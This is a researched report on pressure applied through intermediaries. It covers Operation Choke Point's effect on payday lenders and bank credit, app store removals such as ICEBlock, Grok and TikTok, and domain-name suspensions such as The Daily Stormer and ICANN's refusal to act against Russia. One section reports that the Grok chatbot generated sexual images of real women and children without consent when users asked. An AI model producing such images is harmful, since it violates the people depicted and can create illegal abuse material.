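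Baugh's method could miss customers who replaced an online loan with one from a high-street shop, because shops that lend cash don't show up in bank data as payday lenders. The link to Operation Choke Point rests mainly on timing, since neither the Justice Department nor the banks published a list of the lenders they had forced out.

### Loans to other listed trades

Payday lenders were the main target, but the critics' larger complaint was about the other trades on the FDIC's list. *Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2025) measured whether firms in those trades lost access to credit.

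The researchers used confidential loan records that the Federal Reserve collects for its tests of whether large banks could survive a crisis. The records cover every business loan above $1 million at banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and these loans make up about three quarters of business lending by value. The researchers followed 5,670 firms in the listed trades from the second quarter of 2012 to the second quarter of 2016. They left out all financial firms, including payday lenders, and categories that are often illegal, such as Ponzi schemes. Eleven of the banks in the data had come under pressure from the operation, and 19 had not.

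Because the eleven banks came under pressure at different times, the researchers used a *staggered* version of difference-in-differences. Suppose bank A comes under pressure in spring 2013 and bank B a year later, and each has agreed to lend $10 million to similar tobacco wholesalers. By the end of 2013, bank A has cut that amount to $9 million and bank B to $9.9 million. Bank A would probably have made the same $0.1 million cut as bank B without the pressure, so the estimated effect is a cut of $0.9 million. Once bank B comes under pressure, the researchers compare its lending with that of banks still not under pressure. They compared firms of similar size in the same industry and state, so that a bad year for Texan gun shops, for example, would not look like an effect of the operation.

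The comparison is fair only if lending by the two groups of banks would otherwise have moved in the same way. Their lending did move together before the operation, and the eleven banks resembled the other 19 in size, profits and the share of their lending that went to the listed trades. The researchers also found that when a firm borrowed from both kinds of bank at once, the targeted bank cut its lending to that firm by about 7% more than the other bank did. This difference is hard to explain by saying the firms had just become worse borrowers.

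Targeted banks cut the credit they had committed to small and medium firms, those with assets below $250 million, by about 10%. Credit to large firms did not fall significantly. Loans to the small and medium firms also became about two months shorter, compared with an average of 46 months, and banks demanded collateral more often. A firm that had borrowed only from targeted banks became 4.5 percentage points more likely to lose its relationship with one of them in any given quarter.

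But the firms found other lenders. Their chance of starting a relationship with a non-targeted bank in a given quarter rose by 7.9 percentage points, and their total credit did not measurably change. For small and medium firms, the estimated fall in total credit was 0.3%, and the margin of error makes a fall of more than about 2.5% unlikely. Profits and investment did not change either.

The replacement loans carried similar interest rates. But even after counting their new loans, smaller firms had less time to repay and were more likely to have pledged collateral, so Sachdeva and colleagues are slightly too generous in describing the terms as similar. Small and medium firms that were already heavily in debt lost about 3% of their total credit. Large profitable firms increased their committed credit by roughly a quarter, perhaps as insurance against a future cut-off.

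In the University of Rochester's *When Washington tried to starve industries of loans—and failed*, Billy Xu, one of the researchers, compares Operation Choke Point to shutting off one tap in a row of running taps. When one bank gives up business, Xu says, "another bank steps in and takes advantage of that".

### How far the credit study reaches

The study measured large loans, but many of the businesses that complained about the operation needed more basic services, such as a current account and card processing. A gun shop with no loan above $1 million doesn't appear in the data, so it could have lost both services without affecting the results. The study therefore can't show that the operation was harmless to small merchants, and it didn't measure whether they could replace a payment processor.

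There is also some doubt about which banks the operation targeted. The Justice Department's list is redacted, so the researchers relied mainly on a report by the economist Charles Calomiris, an expert witness in the payday lenders' lawsuit against the FDIC. They found other documents that supported his list. If his list includes banks that felt no pressure or omits banks that did, the true cut in lending at targeted banks was probably larger than 10%.

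The industry labels are broad too. Tobacco, pharmaceutical and firearms sellers made up most of the firms, and an industry code can't separate a reputable drug wholesaler from a website that sells pills without a prescription. Banks would have been keen to lend to the wholesaler regardless of what the FDIC published in 2011. The results held when the researchers dropped those three industries, which eases this concern, but the businesses with the worst reputations were the least likely to have a million-dollar bank loan to begin with.

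Within these limits, the study suggests that both sides of the political argument were partly wrong. The inspector general's auditors had found no pressure over gun or tobacco sellers, yet large banks did reduce their lending to small firms in the listed trades. Both findings can be true because the auditors looked only at banks that the FDIC supervised, most of which are small, and because a bank can react to a subpoena without any instruction from an examiner. The critics were therefore right that the operation reached beyond payday lending, but wrong if they thought it had cut off those industries' credit, at least for large loans.

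### When nearly every supplier acts

The FDIC had earlier put pressure on every bank it supervised that had a payday lending programme. In the early 2000s a bank could charge borrowers across the country the interest rates that its home state allowed, so some payday lenders made their loans through banks in permissive states to avoid stricter limits elsewhere. By 2005, 12 of the more than 5,200 banks that the FDIC supervised had such programmes. In February 2006 the agency wrote to the 11 that still did to say that the risks were unacceptable. In one of the letters it identified no fault in the bank's programme. All 11 banks had ended their programmes by August.

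Payday lending continued without these banks. Baugh cites an estimate that online lenders, many of them registered abroad or under Native American tribes, grew from about 10% of the market in 2006 to 33% in 2013. The FDIC's letters may have had little to do with that growth, since shopping of all kinds was moving online. Still, every bank the FDIC approached had complied, and seven years later the Justice Department was pursuing payday lenders through a different set of banks.

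The FDIC had to work harder to stop refund anticipation loans, which are short-term loans against an expected tax refund. Only three of the banks it supervised offered them. In late 2009 and early 2010 it asked those banks for plans to end the loans, but they resisted. The next year the agency sent hundreds of examiners on unannounced visits to 250 tax preparers in 36 states to gather evidence against one of the three. All three had given up the loans by April 2012. A regulator can make this much effort when three banks offer a product, but it could hardly do the same for ordinary business loans, because the FDIC alone supervised 4,138 banks at the end of 2014.

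*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko et al., 2011) traced spam-advertised goods such as pills and counterfeit watches to the banks that took the payments, and found that a few banks handled most of the sales. A follow-up, *Priceless* (McCoy et al., 2012), found that closing the sellers' accounts at such banks hurt their business. Spammers can choose from thousands of web addresses but only a few banks that will knowingly take the risk, so losing one of these banks does much more damage than losing a website.

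Many banks have adopted policies to stop lending to the coal industry, although it is lawful. Sachdeva and colleagues report that Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, found that coal firms could not fully replace the credit they lost and that their operations suffered significantly. This is the most direct challenge to the Operation Choke Point result, because it also concerns bank loans but reaches the opposite conclusion.

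Part of the gap may come from the banks' motives. A bank may leave coal because it expects coal to become less profitable, and other lenders may avoid coal firms for the same reason. In that case, some of the lost credit would have disappeared without any policy. The banks that Operation Choke Point targeted had no such bad news about guns or tobacco, so their competitors had no commercial reason to follow them. Banks also differ in how seriously they take their exit policies. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) found that some banks broke their promises to stop financing mountaintop coal mining, and the effect on the mining companies was unclear.

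### Why some targets could switch and others couldn't

A customer that loses one supplier needs only one other to accept it. If 19 banks remain and each has an independent 20% chance of accepting the customer, the chance that at least one will is 99%. If only three banks serve its trade, the chance falls to 49%. The 20% figure is invented, but the example shows why pressure on eleven large banks achieved so little against borrowers who had 19 others to try, and why a spammer with only a few possible banks was far more vulnerable.

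The number of suppliers matters less when they all refuse for the same reason. If 19 banks share a warning about a customer and each one's chance of accepting the customer drops to 2%, the customer has only about a 32% chance of finding a new bank. The card networks' shared lists of terminated merchants work this way, but business borrowers faced no such list in 2013. Heavy debt acts like a shared warning because every bank can see it, which probably explains why indebted small firms were the exception in the credit study.

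A payment cut-off also takes effect faster than the loss of a loan. A firm whose bank won't renew a loan usually has until the loan falls due to find another, and the loans in the credit study ran for almost four years on average. An online payday lender that loses its bank account immediately becomes unable to make new loans or collect on old ones, and it may run out of money before it finds another bank, even if one exists. A payment cut-off can therefore close a business that would have survived the loss of a loan. The 26 lenders that Baugh followed also faced the problem that any new bank would have been taking on an illegal business while the Justice Department was sending out subpoenas.

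To stop a target, a campaign therefore has to reach most of the suppliers that would take it as a customer before the target can switch to one of them. Operation Choke Point came close to this for unlicensed online lenders but fell far short for firms with ordinary bank loans. Even pressing every large bank might not have been enough. Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that they can predict the result, because finance companies and foreign banks also lend to businesses.

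## When do app stores remove an app under pressure?

Official pressure on app stores has had mixed results. In October 2025 Apple dropped ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, on the day the US attorney general demanded it. Three months later, three senators asked Apple and Google to remove the social network X and its chatbot Grok, which had been producing sexual images of real people without their consent, but both apps stayed in the stores. The developer of an iPhone app in the United States has only Apple's App Store, so a refusal by Apple takes effect at once and no competitor can undo it, whereas a tobacco wholesaler that lost its bank in 2013 had plenty of others to try.

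### How removal works

Apple and Google review apps before release, and later updates, against their own guidelines. Joshua Aaron, the developer of ICEBlock, submitted the app to Apple in February 2025. Apple rejected it at first, then questioned Aaron for about five weeks in messages and video calls, some of which included its lawyers. Aaron compared the app to the Apple Maps feature for reporting speed traps, and Apple approved it in April. This account comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Amended Complaint* (2026), which the foundation filed as one of Aaron's lawyers in a suit against federal officials. Apple is not a defendant and has not had to answer the account in court.

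Apple and Google run a separate store for each country, and each user's account belongs to one of them, so Apple can remove an app in Russia and keep it available in Germany. The companies usually limit a removal to one country when the app breaks a local law, but they can remove it everywhere if it breaks the store's own guidelines. Users can get around a national removal by switching their account to another country, but this takes some effort.

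Removal stops new downloads but normally leaves installed copies in place. Apple told Aaron that existing users could keep ICEBlock but could not download it again or restore it from a backup if they deleted it. Aaron could also no longer send updates, including security fixes. ICEBlock had more than a million users when Apple removed it, and that number can only fall as people replace their phones, which is how Aaron has already lost the app.

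Android users can also install apps from a developer's website or a rival store, which is known as *sideloading*. Apple does not allow this on iPhones in the United States, although European Union law has forced it to accept rival stores in the EU. In February 2025, when neither Apple's nor Google's US store carried TikTok, TikTok offered its Android app on its own website but had nothing similar for iPhone users. Google may narrow this gap. In August 2025 it announced that developers would have to verify their identity even for sideloaded apps, starting in four countries in September 2026.

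A service can also survive a removal through its website. ICEBlock had neither a website nor an Android version, and Tsai (2025) predicted in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store* that the removal would eventually end the service. Aaron had been working on an Android version but gave it up because he expected Google to refuse it. He could still have released it outside Google's store, though it would probably have reached far fewer people.

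### Removals sought by governments abroad

China's demand in 2017 had a legal basis, because the government had begun to require licences for virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get past the country's internet filters. Apple told two US senators that it removed 674 VPN apps from its Chinese store that year. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, said that Apple would rather have kept them but had to "follow the law wherever we do business". Apple also made most of its iPhones in China and sold many there, so the government could have hurt it badly without going to court. Google's store does not operate in China, where Android users rely mainly on stores run by Chinese companies.

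In Hong Kong the legal basis was much weaker. HKmap.live showed the positions of police and protesters during the 2019 demonstrations. Apple first rejected the app, then approved it. Within days *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, accused Apple of helping rioters, and Apple removed the app almost immediately. Apple said that the app broke local laws, which it did not identify, and that the Hong Kong police had confirmed that people used the map to "target and ambush police". The map's website stayed up, and Tsai recalls Apple pointing out that users could still add it to an iPhone's home screen.

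Apple and Google removed an app from their Russian stores on 17 September 2021, the first day of voting in a parliamentary election, after officials threatened to prosecute their staff in Russia. Supporters of Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader, ran the app, which told voters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. Russia had already banned Navalny's organisation as extremist, but the companies had kept the app available for weeks despite official demands. Because voting lasted only three days, even a short removal gave the government most of what it wanted.

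European regulators have made more formal requests about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority asked the company what it did with Italians' personal data, and a day later, before the authority had issued an order, the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy. It was unclear at first who had withdrawn it. In May, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw the app itself. It did not, and in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent users' data to China without the protection that European law requires.

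Kamp used the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires a platform to review such a report promptly and decide for itself whether to act. But a platform that keeps material after learning that it is illegal may lose its protection from liability, so Kamp's report put more legal pressure on the stores than an ordinary letter would have. Neither store announced a removal in the following weeks.

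### ICEBlock

ICEBlock had about 20,000 users in late June 2025. On 30 June CNN broadcast a report on it, and the app soon became one of the most downloaded in Apple's store. Senior officials reacted the same day. The acting head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) accused CNN of inviting violence against agents. Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, said the app looked like obstruction of justice, and Pam Bondi, the attorney general, warned its developer, Joshua Aaron, to "watch out". Apple kept the app in its store for another three months.

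On 24 September 2025 a gunman attacked an ICE office in Dallas, and two detainees died. On 2 October Attorney General Pam Bondi told Fox News Digital that the Justice Department had contacted Apple that day "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", according to Fox Business' *Apple takes down ICE tracking apps after pressure from Bondi DOJ*. Apple had already complied. Reuters' *Apple removes ICE tracking apps after pressure by Trump administration* (2025) called this a rare case of Apple removing an app because the US federal government demanded it, although Apple reports removing many apps each year for foreign governments.

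Apple told Aaron that ICEBlock broke its rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content". That rule covers material about religion, race and other "targeted groups", particularly if it is *likely* to harm them. Apple's notice said only that information about officers' locations *can* be used to harm them, which is a much lower standard. That standard would also rule out drivers' reports of speed traps, yet Apple kept the navigation app Waze and the same feature in its own Maps. A closer precedent is Apple's 2011 ban on apps that crowdsourced the locations of drink-driving checkpoints, which came after four senators asked it to remove them.

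Whether the Dallas gunman used ICEBlock is disputed. Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) said he had used it to track agents. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Apple that there was "no evidence" that such apps played a part. In a July 2026 letter to Raskin, Apple said it had acted out of concern for agents' safety after the shooting, and that the administration's concerns were among those it considered (Sellers, 2026, citing CNN).

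The timing suggests that the shooting alone does not explain the removal. Apple kept ICEBlock for eight days after the shooting, then removed it within hours of the Justice Department's demand. The department might have given Apple new information on 2 October, and Apple's notice refers to information from law enforcement. But Apple did not tell Aaron what that information was, and the department has not released its messages to Apple.

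Google removed similar apps on the same day for breaking its policies, and told Reuters that the Justice Department had not approached it beforehand. Five days later, Bondi told a Senate committee that the department "spoke with Apple and Google". Both statements could be true if the department spoke with Google after the removal. Google may have seen what happened to Apple and removed the apps before anyone asked.

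### The lawsuits over ICEBlock and Eyes Up

Aaron sued Bondi, Noem and other officials on 8 December 2025. He did not sue Apple, because the First Amendment restricts only the government and a private store may choose its apps. He wants a court to declare the pressure unlawful and forbid officials from repeating it, but such a ruling would not force Apple to restore ICEBlock.

The government argues that Apple may have had its own reasons for removing ICEBlock. According to MediaPost's *Trump Admin Battles ICEBlock Creator Over App Store Ouster*, it says that Aaron's complaint offers only "conclusory allegations" about what Bondi told Apple. That description is fair, because the complaint alleges threats but quotes none made to Apple. Aaron can hardly quote any while the government withholds the messages. His lawyers rely on Bondi's public statements, in which she took credit for the removal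 and said she hoped the stores would "continue to comply".

In April 2026, both sides finished arguing over whether the court should dismiss *Aaron v. Bondi*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for the case listed no ruling as of mid-November.

A similar case in Illinois moved faster. Apple had also removed Eyes Up, an app that archives videos of ICE activity, and Facebook had removed a group that shared ICE sightings around Chicago. Their creators sued, and on 17 April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso ordered officials to stop pressuring the companies while the case continued. He found that the officials had demanded the removals and hinted at prosecution if the companies refused (Gibson and Hefter, 2026, *Rosado v. Bondi*). He called the officials' social media posts "thinly veiled threats" (Engadget, *Judge sides with creators of banned ICE trackers*).

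The government settled that case in November and agreed to make the order permanent, according to The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026). The ruling helps Aaron because it treats some of the same officials' public statements as coercion, even without the private messages. But the judge in Aaron's case, Dabney Friedrich, sits in a different court and does not have to follow it. Even in Illinois, the first order came about six months after Apple removed Eyes Up.

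### X and Grok

In early January 2026, X users were asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it was producing sexual images of women and children. On 9 January, the Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján wrote to the chief executives of Apple and Google, asking them to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Elon Musk, who controlled both apps, had dealt with the problem.

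The senators could not order Apple and Google to remove X, so they appealed to the companies' interests. Apple and Google defend their control over apps by arguing that their stores are safer than direct downloads. In a letter quoted in the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, the senators warned that doing nothing would undermine those claims "in public and in court". They also contrasted the companies' inaction with how quickly they had removed apps used to report immigration agents.

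Neither store removed either app, and Apple said little in public. In April, NBC News obtained a letter to the senators in which Apple described what it had done privately. After receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, Apple had found that both apps broke its guidelines and had told their developers to plan better moderation, 9to5Mac reported. It rejected a first update because the changes did not go far enough. Apple then decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok had not. It rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app, according to MacTech (2026). Apple approved Grok after further changes.

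Apple therefore used its control over Grok to get changes without removing the app. The effect of those changes is harder to judge. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) describes a confusing series of new restrictions, some of which users could easily get around. Others were also pressing Musk's companies, so the improvements can't all be credited to Apple. Google kept both apps too, and it is not publicly known whether it made similar threats in private.

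### Why Apple treated them differently

If the stores' rules decided these cases, Grok should have been at greater risk than ICEBlock. Sexual images of real people made without their consent plainly break the rules, and sexual images of children may be criminal. Apple had to stretch a rule about "mean-spirited" content to cover ICEBlock, which its lawyers had examined six months earlier. Still, the rules help explain the different remedies. Grok's developer could restrict image generation and keep the rest of the chatbot, but Aaron could not remove agents' locations from ICEBlock without making the app useless.

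The developers' size probably mattered as well. Aaron was a small developer who gave ICEBlock away. Musk had publicly threatened in August 2025 to sue Apple over Grok's App Store ranking (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk broadens his long-running feud with OpenAI’s Sam Altman*), and his company xAI sued later that month. Removing Grok would have given Musk further evidence for his claim that Apple favoured a competitor, OpenAI's ChatGPT. Apple negotiated with Grok's developer over several versions, while Aaron learned of ICEBlock's removal from a notice that looked automated and got the same explanation when he objected.

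But size does not reliably protect an app. Apple removed Fortnite, one of the most popular games in the world, within hours in August 2020 when its developer tried to avoid Apple's commission. Apple and Google will drop a large app when keeping it would hurt them more than removing it, and three senators could not put them in that position in January 2026.

Apple's response to a removal request seems to depend on how much harm the person or government asking can do to it. The Justice Department was already suing Apple for allegedly monopolising the smartphone market, and the administration controlled tariffs on the products that Apple imports. Senators Wyden, Markey and Luján belonged to the minority party and could not call a committee hearing on their own. The foreign cases fit this explanation too. China could threaten Apple's factories, and Russia could threaten its employees. The Berlin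 commissioner gave fairly detailed legal grounds for removing a Chinese app, but had less power over Apple and apparently achieved less.

Power alone does not explain the timing, because the administration had the same power over Apple in July 2025, when officials were already calling ICEBlock illegal. Between then and Apple's removal of the app in October, people died at an ICE office and the Justice Department made its demand to Apple directly. Officials with little power over Apple also sometimes succeed, as senators did in 2011 over drink-driving checkpoint apps. Those apps had few defenders and earned Apple very little, so it had little to lose by agreeing.

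Apple most likely removed ICEBlock because a powerful official asked it to directly and losing the app would do Apple little harm. The shooting probably also gave Apple a reason it could defend in public. The evidence doesn't show which of these mattered most. Comparing ICEBlock with Grok can't separate the effect of the opponent's power from that of the developer's weakness, because ICEBlock had both a stronger opponent and a weaker developer. A better comparison with Grok would be an app from a small developer that a few senators targeted in 2026.

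### The TikTok law

In April 2024, Congress passed a law aimed at TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Unless ByteDance sold TikTok's US business by 19 January 2025, the law barred app stores from distributing or updating the app in the United States and hosting companies from supporting its distribution. These bans applied only to the companies, so people who already had TikTok could keep using it without penalty.

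The maximum penalty was $5,000 for each user who accessed, maintained or updated the app because of the violation. TikTok claimed 170 million American users. If a store had supplied the app to half of them, it could have owed as much as $425 billion, more than Apple's annual sales. A court was unlikely to impose that much, but 1% of it would still have been over $4 billion.

TikTok and ByteDance challenged the law before it took effect. They lost in the Supreme Court on 17 January 2025, after a public argument about national security and free speech. Aaron could not challenge the demand against ICEBlock beforehand, because he learned of it after Apple had complied.

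Apple and Google removed TikTok late on 18 January, and TikTok shut down its US service at about the same time. The next day President-elect Donald Trump promised that companies would face no penalty for keeping it running. The service was back within hours, which meant its hosting companies had relied on his promise. On 20 January Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days.

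Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their US stores for more than three weeks. The president's order did not repeal the law, and the government normally has five years to sue for a civil penalty, so a later administration could have brought a case over downloads made in January 2025. The stores restored TikTok on 13 February, after the Justice Department assured them in writing that they would not be liable. Attorney General Bondi told companies in later letters that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" claims against them over TikTok. It is doubtful that an attorney general can excuse violations of a statute so broadly, and no court has ruled on the question.

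Trump extended the non-enforcement period several times. In January 2026, about a year after the deadline Congress had set, a new joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over TikTok's US business. The executive had in effect suspended a law that Congress passed with large majorities and the Supreme Court upheld unanimously.

The stores hesitated over TikTok because a statute stays in force even when officials promise not to enforce it. Apple did not hesitate in the same way over ICEBlock, where it faced a request that an official could withdraw with a phone call. But the promise not to enforce the TikTok law also gave the executive branch a new way to apply informal pressure. When Bondi demanded ICEBlock's removal in October 2025, both stores were distributing TikTok, relying on her department's assurances. Nobody has shown that she mentioned this to Apple, but it may have influenced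 Apple even if she didn't.

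## When do domain companies take a website's name away?

Domain companies obey court orders, and they act quickly against names that criminals use for phishing or malware. They seldom act on complaints about what a website publishes. When they do, the site can usually return under another name, whereas an iPhone developer has no alternative when Apple refuses an app. The neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer lost at least ten names in the six months after August 2017 but was still publishing in early 2026.

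### How a name works

Every website runs on a server with a numeric address, and the domain name system (DNS) translates names into these addresses. When someone types example.org, a computer at their internet provider queries one of the system's *root servers* to find the list of .org names. It then looks up example.org in that list to find the site's *name server*, which supplies the numeric address.

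A *registry* keeps the list of names under an ending such as .org. *Registrars* such as GoDaddy sell the names and pass the details to the registry. ICANN, a non-profit in California, coordinates the system. It has contracts with the registries of general endings such as .com and accredits the registrars that sell names under them, but it has much less control over country endings such as .ru.

A registrar can suspend a name by setting its status to *clientHold*, and a registry can do the same with *serverHold*. Either way, the registry stops publishing the name's entry, so the name stops working. A registrar can also refuse to register a name, delete it, transfer it to someone else, or lock it so that its owner can't move it to another registrar. The owner has a contract with the registrar but usually none with the registry, much as a merchant has none with Visa.

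Suspending a name doesn't affect the server, so the owner can register a new name, point it at the same machine and be back online the same day, although old links and email addresses will no longer work. A domain company also can't remove just one page. ICANN's *Advisory*, a guide to its contracts, warns that suspending a name takes down all the legitimate material and email that depend on it.

### Seizures and the 2011 bills

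The registries for .com and .org are American, so a US court can order them to redirect a name even if its owner and server are abroad. In *Internet Infrastructure & IP Censorship*, Post (2015) reports that the Department of Homeland Security had seized thousands of names this way over alleged copyright infringement. The department used civil forfeiture, a procedure for confiscating property linked to a crime. Visitors to a seized name saw a banner with the agencies' logos.

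A judge can approve such a seizure after hearing only the government's side. In November 2010 agents seized Dajaz1.com, a hip-hop blog whose owner said record companies had sent him some of the songs it linked to. The government held the name for a year and returned it in December 2011 without bringing a case. Court records unsealed later showed that it had secretly obtained extensions while waiting for the recording industry to supply evidence.

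In January 2011 the US government seized the .com and .org names of Rojadirecta, a Spanish site that linked to sports broadcasts, although Spanish courts had found the site lawful. Rojadirecta moved to non-US domains and stayed online, which made the seizure less effective. A US judge declined to return the names early, partly because the site could tell its users about its new addresses, which made the harm look smaller. The government gave the names back in August 2012.

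Two bills introduced in Congress in 2011, the Stop Online Piracy Act and the Protect IP Act, would have dealt with sites with foreign domain endings. An American court can't easily give orders to a foreign registry, such as France's, so the bills would have let courts order American internet providers to stop translating a foreign site's name into its address. They also covered registrars, registries and payment companies.

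Opponents argued that the bills would damage a basic feature of the internet, which is that a name leads to the same place wherever the reader is. Post quotes an influential statement against courts acting on little more than a prosecutor's application. Congress dropped both bills in January 2012 after mass protests. GoDaddy had supported the Stop Online Piracy Act, and customers protested by moving thousands of names to competitors, which shows how easily a customer in good standing can change registrars.

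### A sanctions listing in 2026

Changing registrar is much harder for a customer under US sanctions. On 26 August 2026 the US Treasury listed Autistici/Inventati, an Italian non-profit that hosted websites and email, under a counter-terrorism order. It accused the group of ties to "violent far-left extremism", according to JURIST's *US Treasury sanctions Palestine Action, two other groups over alleged terrorism ties* (2026). Two days later Public Interest Registry, which runs .org, put autistici.org on serverHold. The Jerusalem Post reported that the registry said the law required this.

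The registry may have been able to wait longer before suspending the domain. *General License No. 36* (2026), issued by OFAC, the Treasury office that runs sanctions, gave people until 25 September to wind down their dealings with the group. The Internet Society's Italian chapter objected to the suspension in a letter to the registry, *Disabling of the autistici.org domain name by PIR* (2026).

The group soon announced that it was closing. Losing its name was not the only cause, because PayPal had suspended its account on 27 August and its Italian bank did the same on 1 September. But a new name would have been hard to get. The Next Web's *Italian hosting collective Autistici/Inventati is shutting down after a US terrorist designation* explains that foreign companies that keep serving a listed group risk US penalties themselves. A registrar in another country therefore had the same reason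 to refuse as an American one.

### The Daily Stormer

The companies that dropped The Daily Stormer were under no such rule. On 12 August 2017 a far-right driver killed Heather Heyer, who was protesting against a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. The site's editor, Andrew Anglin, published an article mocking her. The next day GoDaddy gave the site 24 hours to move its domain name to another registrar, citing its terms of service.

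Anglin moved the name to Google's registrar on Monday 14 August. Reporters noticed the transfer at 1:30 pm, and by 2:20 pm Google had told them it was cancelling the registration, according to updates in Gizmodo's *GoDaddy Gives Daily Stormer 24 Hours to Live* (2017).

The name then passed to a registrar that hid owners' contact details through a privacy service from Tucows, a large domain company. Tucows explained in *Clarifying the Daily Stormer issue* (2017) that it had only withdrawn the privacy service and had never been the registrar, contrary to some accounts that it cancelled the registration. It was also watching for attempts to transfer the name to its resellers so that they could refuse, much as card networks keep lists of terminated merchants, but on a smaller and less formal scale.

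On 15 August someone registered a Russian name for The Daily Stormer through the registrar RU-CENTER and paid for a year. Meduza's *Booted from GoDaddy and Google, American neo-Nazi website The Daily Stormer* (2017) reported that the name lasted less than a day, after Russia's internet regulator intervened. The site had meanwhile opened on Tor, a network where addresses need no registrar but readers need special software. Cloudflare, which had protected the site from attacks, dropped it on 16 August.

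The registrar Namecheap cancelled the site's .lol name after two days. Its chief executive wrote in *Inciting Violence vs Freedom of Speech* (Kirkendall, 2017) that the site had crossed from free speech into incitement, relying mainly on one sentence about Jews and ovens. An American court would probably have required more, since the First Amendment protects even vile advocacy unless it is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. As a private company, Namecheap didn't need a court's agreement to cancel the name.

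The site spent the autumn moving between different countries' domain names. An Albanian name lasted four days. The Austrian registry removed another after local politicians complained. Iceland's registry withdrew a third because Anglin would not disclose his address for a routine identity check, so it did not have to judge the site's content. A .cat name, meant for Catalan culture, lasted about two weeks. The site also used names from Hong Kong and the Caribbean island of Anguilla. In February 2018 it lost a .top name and registered a .name one through a company based in China.

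Nearly every company that noticed The Daily Stormer refused it, often within days, but the site survived because its owner could always try again elsewhere. There are hundreds of registrars and more than a thousand domain endings, a name costs a few dollars, and the site needed only one working name at a time. Each move presumably lost it some readers who never found the new address.

Whether a registrar lets the owner transfer the name also matters. GoDaddy let Anglin take the site's name elsewhere. Later that month stormfront.org, the address of an older white supremacist forum, went on clientHold, and its managers could not transfer it, according to SPLC's *Waning Storm* (2017). An owner who can't transfer a name can still buy a new one, but loses the one readers know.

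### ICANN, Ukraine and Russia

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domain endings (.ru, .рф and .su), help revoke the security certificates of sites that used them, and shut down root servers in Russia. He argued that Russian propaganda sites had made the war's atrocities possible.

ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request within days. OnlineDomain's *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!* (2022) reproduces both letters. Marby wrote that global policies did not let ICANN disconnect a country's domain ending on its own initiative, and that its main role was to check requests from authorised parties within that country. Other organisations issued the certificates, and independent operators ran the root servers. He added that ICANN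 had "no sanction-levying authority" and had to stay neutral "regardless of the provocations".

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. ICANN did not issue the certificates and could not revoke them. Marby was less direct about the root servers, because the numeric address in Fedorov's letter belongs to one that ICANN operates. But closing the Russian copies would have achieved little, since Russian networks could have used copies elsewhere.

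Marby refused to remove the endings on grounds of authority and trust. ICANN manages the central list of endings, so the obstacle was not mainly technical. If it had removed .ru for Ukraine, other governments would have asked it to remove their own enemies' endings. The removal would also have affected every site under .ru, including those of Russians who opposed the war. Russian providers could probably have kept the names working inside Russia with their own copy of the list, so the people Fedorov most wanted to reach could still have seen the propaganda.

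The Russian state has more influence over individual .ru names than ICANN does. *Domain Name Denial in Russia* examined the stakeholders of the body that governs .ru and .рф and concluded that the government may have controlled it since 2015 through Kremlin loyalists. The study gives the removal of The Daily Stormer's Russian name as an example of how the government might use that control.

Russia also orders internet providers to block sites under legislation dating from 2012. A VPN can get around such a block, but it doesn't help when the registry has removed the name, because the name then stops working everywhere. According to the study, blocking websites at least has a basis in legislation, while removing names depends on private arrangements between the government and the registry.

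### Reports from approved notifiers

Private arrangements exist in the United States too. A registry may agree in advance to prioritise reports from a particular organisation, often called a *trusted notifier*. This may be a hotline for reporting child abuse images or, in some agreements, a film industry association. The notifier typically investigates a site, collects evidence and contacts the site's registrar or host before reporting it to the registry. The registry then reviews the report and either asks the registrar to act or suspends the name itself.

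The practical case for this is that registry staff are not copyright experts and should not have to examine images of child abuse. An experienced notifier can also save them from sorting through thousands of poor complaints.

But the notifier is not a judge, and it may have a commercial interest in the result. In *Addressing Infringement*, the law professor Bridy argues that agreements with copyright owners turn the companies that run the internet's addressing system into regulators of content, and warns that others could easily adapt the same procedures to censor unpopular material. The danger seems smallest where the notifier reports something that is easy to recognise and illegal almost everywhere, and greatest where a court might well disagree with the notifier.

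### Phishing and malware

ICANN's contracts now require action only on a narrow set of technical harms called *DNS abuse*: malware, networks of hijacked computers, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting users to fraudulent sites) and spam that delivers any of these. Registrars and registries of general endings have had to respond to such abuse since 5 April 2024.

A registrar with "actionable evidence" of abuse must promptly take reasonable steps to stop or disrupt it. A registry must at least refer the domain name to the registrar or act itself. ICANN sets no fixed deadline, but its guide gives two examples of a suitable response.

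In the first example, a registrar learns that a five-day-old name leads only to a fake login page for a large bank. It confirms this and suspends the name within two business days. In the second, criminals have put a phishing page on part of a car dealership's three-year-old website. Suspension would cut off the company's email and all its franchises, so within three business days the registrar asks the company to remove the page.

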